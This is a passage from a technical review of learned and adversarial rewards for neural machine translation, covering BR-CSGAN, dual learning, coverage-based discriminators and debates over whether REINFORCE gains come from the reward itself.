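| … will now resign this week. | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.48 | −0.16 |

BLEU alone scores the false translation above the faithful paraphrase. The discriminator alone gives a negative reward to the reference, which the model already overuses. With the mixture, the reference and the paraphrase get similar positive rewards, and the false translation gets a negative one. This depends on a perfect discriminator. If $D$ were 0.5 for all three, only the BLEU part would differ, and the false translation would again score higher than the paraphrase, 0.18 to 0.09.

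### What the discriminator can compare

BR-CSGAN's discriminator is a convolutional network, like the one in Adversarial-NMT, but it processes the source sentence and the translation separately. It passes one set of filters over the source sentence and keeps each filter's highest response, which gives a list of numbers, $c_x$. Another set of filters does the same for the translation and produces $c_y$. The network then joins the two lists, multiplies them by a weight matrix and turns the result into a probability.

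That last step has a consequence that Yang and colleagues don't discuss. A weighted sum over two joined lists is the sum of two separate parts, so the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)} = v_x\cdot c_x + v_y\cdot c_y$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are weights. The source part is the same for every translation of a given sentence. It can raise or lower all their scores together, but it can't change their order. If the program followed the published formula, the discriminator ranked translations of a sentence by how human they looked as text in the target language, without checking them against the source, much as the Microsoft classifier of 2001 did. It could not have learned that "will now resign" is wrong for one source sentence and right for another. Adversarial-NMT's grid of word pairs doesn't have this limitation.

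In such a system, only the BLEU part of the reward depends on what the particular sentence should say. That may be a better reason to keep BLEU than the one Yang and colleagues gave.

### Scoring unfinished sentences

Neither the discriminator nor BLEU can score an unfinished translation, so Adversarial-NMT gave every token the reward of the finished one. If that reward is −0.16 for "The minister will now resign this week.", training lowers the probability of all eight tokens, including the seven that match the reference.

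BR-CSGAN instead finishes each partial sentence several times, as SeqGAN does. These sampled endings are called Monte Carlo rollouts. With $N$ of them, the reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\lambda\big(D(x, y^{(n)}) - 0.5\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{BLEU}(y^{(n)}, y^*)\Big]$$

Each $y^{(n)}$ begins with the same $t$ tokens. The last token needs no rollouts because the sentence is already complete. After "The minister will", some endings affirm the resignation and others deny it, so "will" gets a middling reward. After "The minister will now", most endings are wrong, so the average drops and "now" gets most of the blame.

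Yang and colleagues set $N$ to 20. For a translation of 25 tokens, that means 20 endings from each of 24 positions, or 480 endings. If every completed translation is also 25 tokens long, the generator has to produce 6,000 extra tokens to calculate the rewards for 25. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found the method too slow. Yu and colleagues had suggested using a simpler, faster model to write the endings, but they too used the generator.

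In tests of the 2017 version on Chinese–English, using 5 or 10 rollouts either did not improve on the starting model or made training unstable. The average BLEU score on three test sets was 27.73 with 15 rollouts, 28.14 with 20, 28.18 with 25 and 28.17 with 30.

Averaging noisy scores should produce this pattern. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of $N$, so going from 5 rollouts to 20 halves it, while going from 20 to 30 removes less than a fifth of the remaining error. A single token often changes the final reward only a little, and if the noise is larger than that change, the token's reward gives almost no information about the token.

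### Keeping the two networks in balance

As in Adversarial-NMT, the two networks first train separately, but here the discriminator stops training when it reaches a chosen accuracy. Then they take turns, one update each. After each generator update, the generator produces 5,000 new translations for the discriminator to train on.

Yang and colleagues started adversarial training with discriminators that were 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% accurate. Only the one at 80% worked well, and they settled on 82%. They also tried recurrent networks as discriminators, but these passed 90% accuracy after a few updates and made training unstable.

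A weak discriminator fails because its scores are mostly noise. A very accurate one gives good and bad samples almost the same adversarial reward, about −0.5, so training lowers the probability of all of them without favouring any.

Wu and colleagues found that the discriminator's learning rate made little difference in Adversarial-NMT. The baselines may explain part of the contrast with BR-CSGAN. Adversarial-NMT used a moving average of past rewards, which adjusts when all the rewards fall together. BR-CSGAN always subtracts 0.5, which is the right value only once the discriminator can no longer distinguish human translations from machine translations. Until then, most samples get a negative adversarial reward. Lowering the probability of a bad translation raises the probability of other outputs, and with so many possible outputs, those may be worse.

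BR-CSGAN has two safeguards against this kind of instability, one of which is weight clipping. After each discriminator update, the training program resets any weight above 1 to 1 and any below −1 to −1. The technique comes from the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs an unlimited score instead of a probability. Clipping keeps that score from changing too sharply between similar inputs. Yang and colleagues kept the probability, so clipping mainly made it harder for their discriminator to output values very close to 0 or 1.

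The other is teacher forcing. After each REINFORCE update, the generator trains once on a real sentence pair, with a fixed reward of 1 for the reference. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), which introduced the fixed reward for human text, acknowledges that this amounts to a step of maximum likelihood training. It also proposes a variant in which the discriminator scores the human text, and the generator trains on it only if the score is above the baseline. Yang and colleagues used the fixed reward and found training unstable without it. So even at $\lambda = 1$, where the reward doesn't include BLEU, half of the generator's updates still train it to reproduce references.

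By the end of training in the 2017 version, the discriminator's accuracy had fallen to about 60%, close to the 50% expected if the generator translated like a person. Yang and colleagues then trained the discriminator for four more passes through the data, and its accuracy rose to 95%. Some of that rise may be memorisation, but it suggests that the translations were still easy to tell from human ones and that the discriminator had partly fallen behind the generator.

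They wanted the more accurate discriminator for cleaning data, although a discriminator with 95% accuracy had been useless as a starting point for adversarial training. The discriminator ranked the pairs in the training corpus by how likely the translation was to be human. A new model trained on the top 600,000 pairs beat one trained on 600,000 random pairs by an average of 0.74 BLEU.

All this is expensive. Adversarial training took about as long as pre-training the generator, so it roughly doubled the total time.

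### How much did each part add?

Yang and colleagues tested BR-CSGAN on two generators, a recurrent network of the kind used in Adversarial-NMT and a Transformer. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced recurrence with attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the others. It soon became the standard architecture for language models. The Chinese–English scores are averages over three test sets.

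| Generator and reward | Chinese–English BLEU | Gain | English–German BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, maximum likelihood only | 33.94 | | 21.2 | |
| Recurrent, BLEU only ($\lambda=0$) | 34.52 | 0.58 | 21.75 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent, discriminator only ($\lambda=1$) | 35.05 | 1.11 | 22.1 | 0.9 |
| Recurrent, mixed ($\lambda=0.7$) | 35.77 | 1.83 | 22.89 | 1.69 |
| Transformer, maximum likelihood only | 41.80 | | 27.30 | |
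| Transformer, BLEU only ($\lambda=0$) | 42.14 | 0.34 | 27.49 | 0.19 |
| Transformer, discriminator only ($\lambda=1$) | 42.30 | 0.50 | 27.75 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, mixed ($\lambda=0.8$) | 42.61 | 0.81 | 27.92 | 0.62 |

In all four comparisons, the mixture did best, followed by the discriminator and then BLEU. The mixture's gain is also close to the sum of the two separate gains, as would be expected if BLEU and the discriminator corrected different faults. But the mixture had a small advantage because Yang and colleagues chose its $\lambda$ by performance on a development set.

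A term's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and how much it varies between samples, so the discriminator may not have more influence than BLEU even at its best weights, 0.7 and 0.8. For example, if $D$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and BLEU from 0.1 to 0.6, then with $\lambda = 0.7$ the discriminator can change the reward by up to 0.14 and BLEU by up to 0.15.

The gains shrink on the stronger model. On Chinese–English, the mixture added 1.83 BLEU to the recurrent network and 0.81 to the Transformer. On English–German, it added 1.69 and 0.62. In 2018, replacing the recurrent network with a Transformer, without any new reward, raised BLEU far more than the mixture did, by 7.86 points on Chinese–English and 6.1 on English–German.

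It is strange that training on BLEU alone gave the smallest gain in BLEU. The baselines may be partly responsible here too, since the discriminator's reward has one and the BLEU reward doesn't. A baseline had clearly helped when Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained on BLEU, so a fairer test would have included one for BLEU as well. The ablation shows that the discriminator did better in this setup, but not that it is a better signal than BLEU.

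Some of the improvement may also have come simply from further training. In 2017, Yang and colleagues checked this by continuing ordinary maximum likelihood training at the low learning rate they used for adversarial training. This raised their recurrent Chinese–English model by 0.71 BLEU, nearly half of the 1.62 gained from adversarial training. Choshen and colleagues later raised a more serious doubt. They repeated the BLEU part of the setup with a constant reward and got almost the same gain, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce this result.

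### What does BLEU hold in place?

BLEU doesn't change as the discriminator trains, so it still lowers the reward for output that moves away from the reference, even when the discriminator has learned to give high scores for an irrelevant feature. But BLEU can't offset a large error in the discriminator's score. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the adversarial part of the reward can vary by 0.7 and the BLEU part by only 0.3.

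Outside translation, the combination had another use, which was to keep the model from exploiting the fixed score. *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models* (Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, 2017) mixed a discriminator with fixed scores to generate molecules and melodies. When molecules were rewarded only for solubility, the model produced trivial ones, such as a single nitrogen atom or a plain chain of carbon atoms. Adding the discriminator produced more complex molecules but lowered the solubility score from 0.78 to 0.55, compared with 0.30 for maximum likelihood training.

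In BR-CSGAN, adding the discriminator to the reward raised the BLEU score, even though a second goal would be expected to lower it. Training on BLEU alone had apparently left the model far below the highest BLEU it could reach, so there was little over-optimisation for the discriminator to prevent.

BLEU also changes which translations the model ends up producing. With a discriminator alone, the net reward is the same for every translation once the generator matches human translators. With the mixture, translations close to the reference still earn more, so training keeps making them more likely. In the minister's case, the reference wording has a BLEU advantage of 0.69 over the paraphrase, which adds 0.21 to its reward when $\lambda$ is 0.7. To cancel this, $D$ would have to be 0.30 higher for the paraphrase, for example 0.65 against 0.35 for the reference. For a perfect discriminator, these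 values mean that the model uses the reference wording nearly twice as often as people do and the paraphrase about half as often. This partly restores the bias against valid paraphrases that the learned reward was supposed to remove.

A reward that mixes in BLEU still needs a reference, so it can only score translations of sentences that already have a human translation. A trained discriminator on its own can also score translations of the many sentences that don't have one.

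The instability that makes BLEU attractive still occurs with models newer than those of 2018. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that an adversarial reward for a large language model was unstable on its own, and they added a prediction of BLEU to it.

The BR-CSGAN results don't show whether such a mixture improves translation, because Yang and colleagues measured success only in BLEU, which was also part of the reward and the score they used to choose $\lambda$. The results with $\lambda = 1$ are less circular, since BLEU was not in the reward, but the gains of 0.45 to 1.11 points are still measured only in BLEU.

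## Can a learned reward check that the meaning was carried over?

A discriminator may reward a fluent mistranslation, because the mistranslation can pass for human work. In an example from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), police surround a man in the German source, but an NMT system writes that "police stabbed him". A perfect discriminator would catch this error, because people almost never translate the German that way, but a real one may judge by style instead. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reader can judge fluency from the translation alone but needs the source to judge adequacy.

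Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often translations are fluent but wrong in meaning. They trained German–English systems on medical texts and tested them on software texts, laws, subtitles and the Koran. For "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" (but be subtle about it), the neural system produced a sentence about patients with kidney problems. One of the researchers rated 100 sentences from each domain, judging fluency without seeing the source. On the non-medical texts, 35% of the neural system's translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% for a statistical system. Rewarding translations for sounding human would do little to prevent such errors.

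### Translating back to the source

If a translation keeps the meaning, translating it back should recover the source. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned this into a reward that needs no reference. They trained an English–French model and a French–English model together on unpaired English and French text. A round that starts from an English sentence $s$ has four steps:

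1. The English–French model produces two candidate translations by beam search.
2. A French language model, trained only on French text, computes how probable each candidate $y$ is as a French sentence.
3. The French–English model computes the probability of recovering $s$ from $y$.
4. REINFORCE updates the English–French model, and the French–English model trains to make $s$ more probable given $y$.

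The next round starts from a French sentence, and the models exchange roles. The reward is

$$r(y) = \alpha \log P_{\text{LM}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\log P(s \mid y)$$

Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the reward depends almost entirely on recovering the source.

Suppose the sentence about the minister comes from the German "Der Minister wird diese Woche nicht zurücktreten". A language model may score "will now resign" as highly as "will not resign", but a good reverse model is unlikely to recover "nicht" (not) from it, so the false translation gets a lower reward. The accurate translation "is staying in office" also gets a lower reward, because the reverse model would probably translate it back as "bleibt im Amt". The reward checks the meaning, but like BLEU it favours literal translations.

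Translating a sentence back into its source language can also miss errors. If one model translates "Montag" (Monday) as "Tuesday" and the other translates "Tuesday" as "Montag", the source comes back perfectly. To start with reasonable translations, Xia and colleagues first trained both models on paired sentences. They then used mini-batches in which half the sentences were paired, and gradually phased the paired sentences out. They hoped that later versions could learn from scratch, but one reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, doubted that the feedback would be strong enough.

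The table compares ordinary translation with the round trip, both in BLEU, before and after dual learning.

| Direction and paired data | Translation before | Translation after | Round trip before | Round trip after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, 12 million pairs | 29.92 | 32.06 | 39.92 | 51.84 |
| French–English, 12 million pairs | 27.49 | 29.78 | 45.05 | 54.65 |
| English–French, 10% of the pairs | 25.32 | 28.73 | 28.28 | 48.94 |
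| French–English, 10% of the pairs | 22.27 | 27.50 | 32.63 | 50.38 |

Translation improved in every case, most of all when there was little paired data. But round-trip scores, which measure how well one model recovers the original sentence from the other's translation, improved far more. After dual learning, the English–French model trained on a tenth of the data still translated worse than the ordinary model trained on all of it (28.73 against 29.92), yet its round-trip score was 9 points higher.

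Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Learning*, estimated how often a wrong translation survives the round trip. They counted an English–German translation as correct if its BLEU score was above 10. Of the test sentences that failed the round trip before dual learning, 30% passed afterwards with a correct German translation, 28% passed with a wrong one, and 42% still failed. The 28% may be too high, since a valid paraphrase can score below 10. Zhao and colleagues also sent sentences through a third language, so that an error had to survive another translation. With 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair, this added an average of 1.45 BLEU to the 1.93 gained from ordinary dual learning.

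Some of the benefit is more simply explained by back-translation, an established technique that step 4 includes. The reverse model trains on a machine-translated source paired with a real sentence in its target language. On German–English, Zhao and colleagues got 34.15 BLEU from ordinary training, 37.17 from back-translation and 38.06 from dual learning. On English–German, the scores were 29.79, 30.43 and 32.18, so back-translation explains much less of the gain in that direction.

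A model can also learn to recover the source without translating it well. *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction* (2016) adds a component that rebuilds the source from the translation model's internal states. When Müller and colleagues tried this, the task soon became trivially easy. They worried that the model could store the source in those states, so they made it rebuild the source from the translated words instead. This lowered the share of fluent but inadequate translations from 35% to 29%.

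*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) used dual learning in its large Chinese–English system, and round-trip rewards still help languages with little paired text. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) compared the recovered English with the original using chrF++, a score based mainly on shared character sequences. Translation from English improved for all six languages they tested. For Central Aymara, chrF++ rose from 24.38 to 28.13 with the smaller of their two models. When they instead scored the recovered English with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, the reward rose while the Aymara translations collapsed.

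### A reverse translation model as the discriminator

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Bidirectional Generative Adversarial Networks for Neural Machine Translation*, built the discriminator from a reverse translation model to prevent overfitting. An ordinary discriminator trains on one human translation and a few machine translations of each source sentence, so its scores for other translations can be badly wrong. A translation model spreads its probability over all possible sentences, so raising the probability of one lowers that of the others.

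For a source sentence $x$ and a generated translation $y'$, the discriminator's score is

$$D(x,y') = P(y')\,P(x \mid y')$$

where a fixed language model supplies $P(y')$ and the reverse translation model supplies $P(x \mid y')$. The logarithm of this score has the same two terms as the dual-learning reward, but with equal weights, so naturalness matters far more. The reverse model learns to score human translations high and generated ones low. The two translation models then exchange roles, so that each trains as both generator and discriminator. Paired sentences remain part of training throughout, which should make shared errors like the Monday–Tuesday swap less likely.

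The formula as written gives extremely small rewards. If the reverse model gives each of 20 source tokens a probability of 0.5, $P(x \mid y')$ is about one in a million, and multiplying by $P(y')$ makes the reward far smaller. Zhang and colleagues presumably rescaled the rewards in their program, although their formulas don't show this.

On the German–English talk subtitles, their system raised BLEU from 27.63 to 29.17, while their own version of Adversarial-NMT reached 28.03 from the same starting model. On Chinese–English, the average rose from 33.86 to 36.19, compared with 35.16 for Adversarial-NMT. Without the discriminative loss, which trains the models to tell human from machine translations, the system still reached 28.59 and 35.46, keeping roughly two thirds of each gain. Most of the improvement apparently came from having two translation models train each other.

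### Grading translations by coverage

An ordinary discriminator is trained to label every machine translation 0, whether it is nearly perfect or leaves out half the sentence. *Neural Machine Translation with Adequacy-Oriented Learning* (Kong, Tu and colleagues, 2018) replaces that label with a grade between 0 and 1, the coverage difference ratio (CDR). CDR is the share of the source words covered by the human translation that the machine translation also covers.

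To decide which words are covered, Kong and colleagues used the translation model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each source word as it produces each target word. They matched every target word with the source word that had the highest weight. A source word counts as covered if at least one target word matches it. They ran the human translation through the same model to get its weights too. If $C_{\text{ref}}$ and $C_{\text{gen}}$ are the sets of source words covered by the reference and the generated translation, then

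$$\text{CDR} = 1 - \frac{|C_{\text{ref}} \setminus C_{\text{gen}}|}{|C_{\text{ref}}|}$$

where the numerator counts the words in the first set that are missing from the second. In one example, a Chinese sentence reports that firefighters rescued a 26-year-old driver trapped in his car, and the machine translation leaves out the rescue. The reference covers seven source words and the machine translation covers four of them, so the CDR is $1 - 3/7 = 0.57$.

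The discriminator learns to predict this grade from the source and the translation, without the reference, and its prediction becomes the reward. Kong and colleagues also tried CDR, BLEU and chrF3 directly as rewards. chrF3 compares character sequences and gives extra weight to how much of the reference the output contains. The table shows their results for a recurrent Chinese–English model. Two people rated the adequacy of 100 translations from four of the systems on a scale from 1 to 5.

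| Reward | BLEU | Human adequacy rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 36.76 | 3.31 |
| BLEU, one sample | 37.44 | |
| BLEU, MRT with 25 samples | 37.92 | |
| chrF3, one sample | 37.75 | |
| Human-or-machine discriminator | 37.59 | 3.57 |
| CDR, one sample | 38.02 | 3.69 |
| Discriminator trained to predict CDR | 38.42 | 3.79 |

With one sample per sentence, rewarding CDR raised BLEU more than rewarding BLEU did. But CDR's lead over MRT was only 0.10, and on German–English it was 0.02. The human ratings are better evidence that the translations became more adequate. The increase from 3.31 to 3.79 is too large to be due to chance, though the 0.10 difference between the last two rows could be.

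Kong and colleagues think that the discriminator trained to predict CDR did better than CDR itself because its scores are smoother. This is plausible because attention weights are noisy, and a network that predicts CDR from the text may average out some of the noise. On source sentences longer than 45 words, the human-or-machine discriminator gave lower BLEU than maximum likelihood training, while the CDR-based rewards still improved on that baseline.

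Changing the translation model helped more than any of these rewards. A version that tracks which source words it has already translated reached 39.13 BLEU with maximum likelihood training alone. Adding the discriminator trained on CDR raised this to 39.81.

CDR can detect omissions, but it doesn't check whether the words are translated correctly. If the model draws mainly on "nicht" when it writes "now", then "will now resign" covers every source word and gets a CDR of 1. Invented content doesn't lower the score either, because the formula counts only missing words.

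The attention weights are also an unreliable guide to which word translates which. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* compares them with the alignments from a standard word-alignment program. The weights and the program agreed on 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, but on only 14.9% for German–English. The weights there seemed to be off by one position, even though the translations were good. A constant shift would affect the reference and the machine translation alike, so it may harm CDR less than the low agreement suggests. On Chinese–English, CDR correlated at 0.64 with the human adequacy ratings.

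### Matching sentences instead of counting words

In *Improving Neural Machine Translation by Achieving Knowledge Transfer with Sentence Alignment Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2019) objected that CDR gives credit for wrong translations and weights minor words the same as important ones. They trained a discriminator to find the right translation of a source sentence among 100 human-written candidates. The 99 wrong candidates came from the surrounding text where possible and otherwise from the rest of the corpus.

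The discriminator turns the source $x$ and a candidate $y$ into lists of 512 numbers, $e_x$ and $e_y$, and computes the score $s(x,y) = e_x \cdot e_y$. Because the two lists are multiplied together, a different source can change which translation scores highest, which was impossible with BR-CSGAN's published formula. Training reduces

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{y^-} \exp\big(s(x,y^-)-s(x,y^+)\big)\Big)$$

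where $y^+$ is the right translation and the sum runs over the wrong candidates $y^-$. On test data, the discriminator ranked the right translation first at least 96.6% of the time.

Shi and colleagues trained the generator on the difference between the discriminator's scores for its translation and for the reference. They did this to avoid the nearly identical rewards that such an accurate discriminator gave in BR-CSGAN, since the difference still gives a strong signal when the translation scores much lower. They also replaced each chosen word with a weighted mixture of words during training, so that the discriminator's gradient could reach the generator without REINFORCE.

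They tried a fixed discriminator and one that kept training to score human translations higher than the generator's. In the table, each discriminator is combined with maximum likelihood training.

| Training | Chinese–English BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 41.19 | 26.52 |
| With a BLEU reward | 41.74 | 26.73 |
| With a fixed discriminator | 41.89 | 27.10 |
| With an updated discriminator | 41.95 | 27.16 |

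Updating the discriminator added only 0.06 BLEU in each language pair. Updating it helped more when training combined the discriminator with a BLEU reward instead of maximum likelihood, adding 0.62 and 0.28. The English–German gains were also measured against a weak baseline, since the original Transformer paper reported a higher score of 27.3 for this model.

One Chinese sentence says that a man went to Hong Kong on Saturday for a visa and has arrived in Beijing for a 10-day visit. The ordinary model left out the visa and wrote that he had come to Beijing "for a 10-day visit to Hong Kong". The discriminator scored this translation 9.91, against 11.15 for the reference and about 11 for the translations from the models trained with it. The discriminator may be worse at catching a one-word error, such as a false "now". The wrong candidates in its training were different sentences, which can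 often be ruled out by names and dates alone, and hardly any would have differed from the right translation by one small word.

### What does a graded reward depend on?

A discriminator that scores adequacy can rank machine translations, so it can also be used to choose among them. Shi and colleagues used theirs to select from 24 candidate translations of each Chinese sentence. The average BLEU score rose to 41.66, from 40.16 for the translation model's top-ranked candidates. But a simple correction for the model's bias towards short translations reached 41.56, so the discriminator may have done little more than favour longer, more complete candidates.

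Grading also removes the conflict between an accurate discriminator and a useful reward, because Kong and colleagues' discriminator becomes more informative as its predictions improve. But even perfect predictions of CDR would give "will now resign" the highest score. *Mending the Holes* (2026) returns to word alignment as a reward, while metrics such as BLEURT learn to grade translations from human ratings.

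## Did the learned reward cause the reported gains?

Besides changing the reward, adversarial training gives the translation model thousands of extra updates, trains it on its own output and, in most of these systems, continues training it on reference translations. Any of these changes could raise BLEU. To find out how much the reward contributes, Choshen and colleagues gave every translation the same reward, regardless of its quality. BLEU rose by almost exactly as much as it had with a real reward.

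That experiment is part of a broader case against reinforcement learning in translation, along with a proof about minimum risk training (MRT) and a simulation of how slowly REINFORCE works.

### What does minimum risk training maximise?

REINFORCE is meant to maximize the expected reward over all the model's possible outputs, while MRT is meant to maximize the average reward within a small set of samples. Choshen and colleagues proved that these goals differ, using a counterexample in which the model has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 0.5, and only three possible outputs.

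| Output | Reward | Probability | At $\theta=0.25$ | At $\theta=0.295$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | $\theta$ | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| b | 0 | $2\theta^2$ | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| c | 0.5 | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.625 | 0.531 |

The expected reward is $\theta + \tfrac12(1-\theta-2\theta^2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. REINFORCE would settle there.

Now suppose MRT draws two outputs at a time, with its exponent $\alpha$ set to 1. If it draws the same output twice, $\theta$ does not change because there is nothing to compare. If it draws a and c, $\theta$ goes up because raising it shifts probability towards the better of the two. If it draws b with either of the others, $\theta$ goes down because raising it would favour b, the worst output. At $\theta = 0.25$, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs, the a–c pairs contribute +0.230, the b–c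 pairs −0.122 and the a–b pairs −0.056. The total is still positive, so MRT overshoots the best value and stops at about 0.295.

The proof is sound, but the harm in this example is tiny. The expected reward at 0.295 is 0.5605, compared with a maximum of 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues add that a different choice of parameter could put the two stopping points arbitrarily far apart, though this would stretch the parameter's scale without changing the rewards. In a 2021 reply, Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that MRT is biased but note that it has worked well anyway. It was the best reinforcement method in their own tests.

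### How quickly can REINFORCE promote a better word?

The simulation raises a more practical problem, which is that REINFORCE learns only from what the model samples. The last layer of a translation model gives each token $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $P_i$. If $r_i$ is the reward for choosing token $i$ and $J$ is the expected reward, the average REINFORCE update to a score is proportional to

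$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = P_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Because of the factor $P_i$, an unlikely token's score changes slowly, however good the token is. Suppose that after "The minister will" a model gives "now" a probability of 0.60 and "not" a probability of 0.05, and spreads the rest over useless words. Let the rewards be 1 for "now", 2 for "not" and 0 for everything else, so that $J$ is 0.70. The score of "now" then rises in proportion to $0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.18$, and that of "not" in proportion to $0.05 \times 1.30 = 0.065$. The score of "now", the wrong word, rises almost three times as fast as that of "not", the right one, and starts to fall only when the expected reward passes 1.

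Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting scores taken from a real Transformer. The right token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens with the highest starting scores earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the right token the most probable only if it had started second. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimated a real training run would provide. MRT had much the same limit. When their real translation model's first choice was wrong, the right token was outside the top three about half the time.

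The simulation overstates how well REINFORCE works in some ways and understates it in others. Its rewards had no noise, and its learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual one, because nothing smaller had any effect. But it treats each position in each sentence separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters, so learning to write "not" in one sentence can help in others. It also counts only one token as correct, so learning to write a good synonym doesn't count as an improvement.

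### A reward of 1 for everything

For the translation experiment, Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English Transformer by maximum likelihood and then with REINFORCE. They used the settings of BR-CSGAN, the system that mixes a discriminator with BLEU, and retuned only the learning rate and the baseline. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73, a small gain that was consistent across trials. With a constant reward of 1, it rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions, which they don't name, gave between 30.73 and 30.84.

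Surprisingly, a constant reward has an effect even though the average update is zero. For example, when a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it samples the likelier token nine times out of ten, and each time the gap between their scores widens by 0.2 times the step size. One time in ten it samples the other token, and the gap narrows by 1.8 times the step size. These updates cancel out in the long run, but the same situation rarely occurs more than a handful of times for a translation model, so in most situations it samples only the likelier token and the gap widens.

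Choshen and colleagues use the term "peakiness effect" for this concentration of probability on tokens that were already likely. They measured it by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. Training on the BLEU reward lowered the translation model's average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. In the simulation, a single step with a constant reward lowered entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

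It is less clear how this would raise BLEU. If a model becomes more confident without changing how it ranks tokens, picking the top token at each step still produces the same translation, so a gain in BLEU requires some change in the ranking. After training, more of the reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, and the pattern was similar with the constant reward. Choshen and colleagues conclude only that gains may come partly from effects unrelated to the reward.

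### Does the criticism extend to discriminators?

Choshen and colleagues copied BR-CSGAN's settings, but their main reward was BLEU, and they report no result for a discriminator. Applying their conclusions to learned rewards is therefore an inference.

The argument about sampling also applies here, because a model can't learn from a word it never tries, however the result is scored. The constant-reward result is less applicable because it depends on a reward that is positive on average. BR-CSGAN had such a reward when it trained on BLEU alone, and those runs had the smallest gains in Yang and colleagues' comparison. With the discriminator alone, most early rewards were probably negative, so most updates would have lowered the probability of the tokens the model favoured. In Adversarial-NMT, the moving-average baseline would soon have stopped this kind of drift, since a constant reward minus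 its own average is zero.

About half of these systems' updates were still maximum likelihood training, which was another source of improvement. A test of the learned reward would keep those updates and shuffle the discriminator's scores among the sampled translations. If BLEU rose just as much, the gains would not depend on which translations the discriminator scored highly.

### When do informative rewards help?

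Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test in two situations. In the first, the model had already trained by maximum likelihood on the same German–English talk subtitles later used for reinforcement learning. In the second, it had trained on a general collection of texts and had to adapt to the subtitles. The reward was again BLEU, and the reinforcement results below are BLEU scores averaged over three runs.

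| Training | Familiar text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, sampling temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 |
| BLEU reward, sampling temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward with a baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
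| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Maximum likelihood on the new references | | 29.38 |

Informative rewards mattered on new text. The best REINFORCE run gained 4.51 BLEU and MRT gained 6.73. BLEU fell during the constant-reward runs, and the reported 20.35 is evidently the starting model's score. Lowering the learning rate tenfold gave an average gain of 0.09.

The same runs are strong evidence against peakiness as a general explanation, because a more confident model is better only if the added probability goes to the right words. The constant reward more than doubled the average probability of the model's top token, the largest increase from reinforcement learning in the table, but the probability of the reference token fell by 0.12. With a BLEU reward and a baseline, the model also became peakier, and the reference token's probability rose by 0.10.

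The test on familiar text is a weaker reply. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce the gain from a constant reward, but their constant reward raised the top token's probability by only about 1%, compared with 25% for the plain BLEU reward. That run can't show whether a much peakier model would have scored higher. Their informative rewards also added little on this text, at most 0.56.

Adversarial-NMT and BR-CSGAN both trained the generator by maximum likelihood and then rewarded it for translations of sentences from the same corpus, so the text was already familiar. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's large gains came on unfamiliar text. Even there, training directly on the references did better than any reward, so a reward is most useful when there are no references to train on.

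### Why the baseline and the temperature matter

On unfamiliar text, most of the model's samples are poor, so a baseline helps training a lot by making the rewards of the worse samples negative. Rescaling the rewards within each batch also makes some of them negative. Rescaling alone added 0.88 BLEU on new text, without making the model's output distribution any more peaked than the plain reward did. Minimum risk training (MRT) has a built-in baseline.

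The temperature $\tau$ controls how adventurous the sampling is. The program divides every token's score by $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution, so unlikely words are sampled more often, and a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens it. Sharper sampling worked better on new text (23.82 against 21.58), presumably because a model that already translates such text poorly produces little worth rewarding when it samples more unlikely words. On familiar text, a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. So low-ranked words can rise, contrary to what the simulation might suggest, but BLEU hardly changed.

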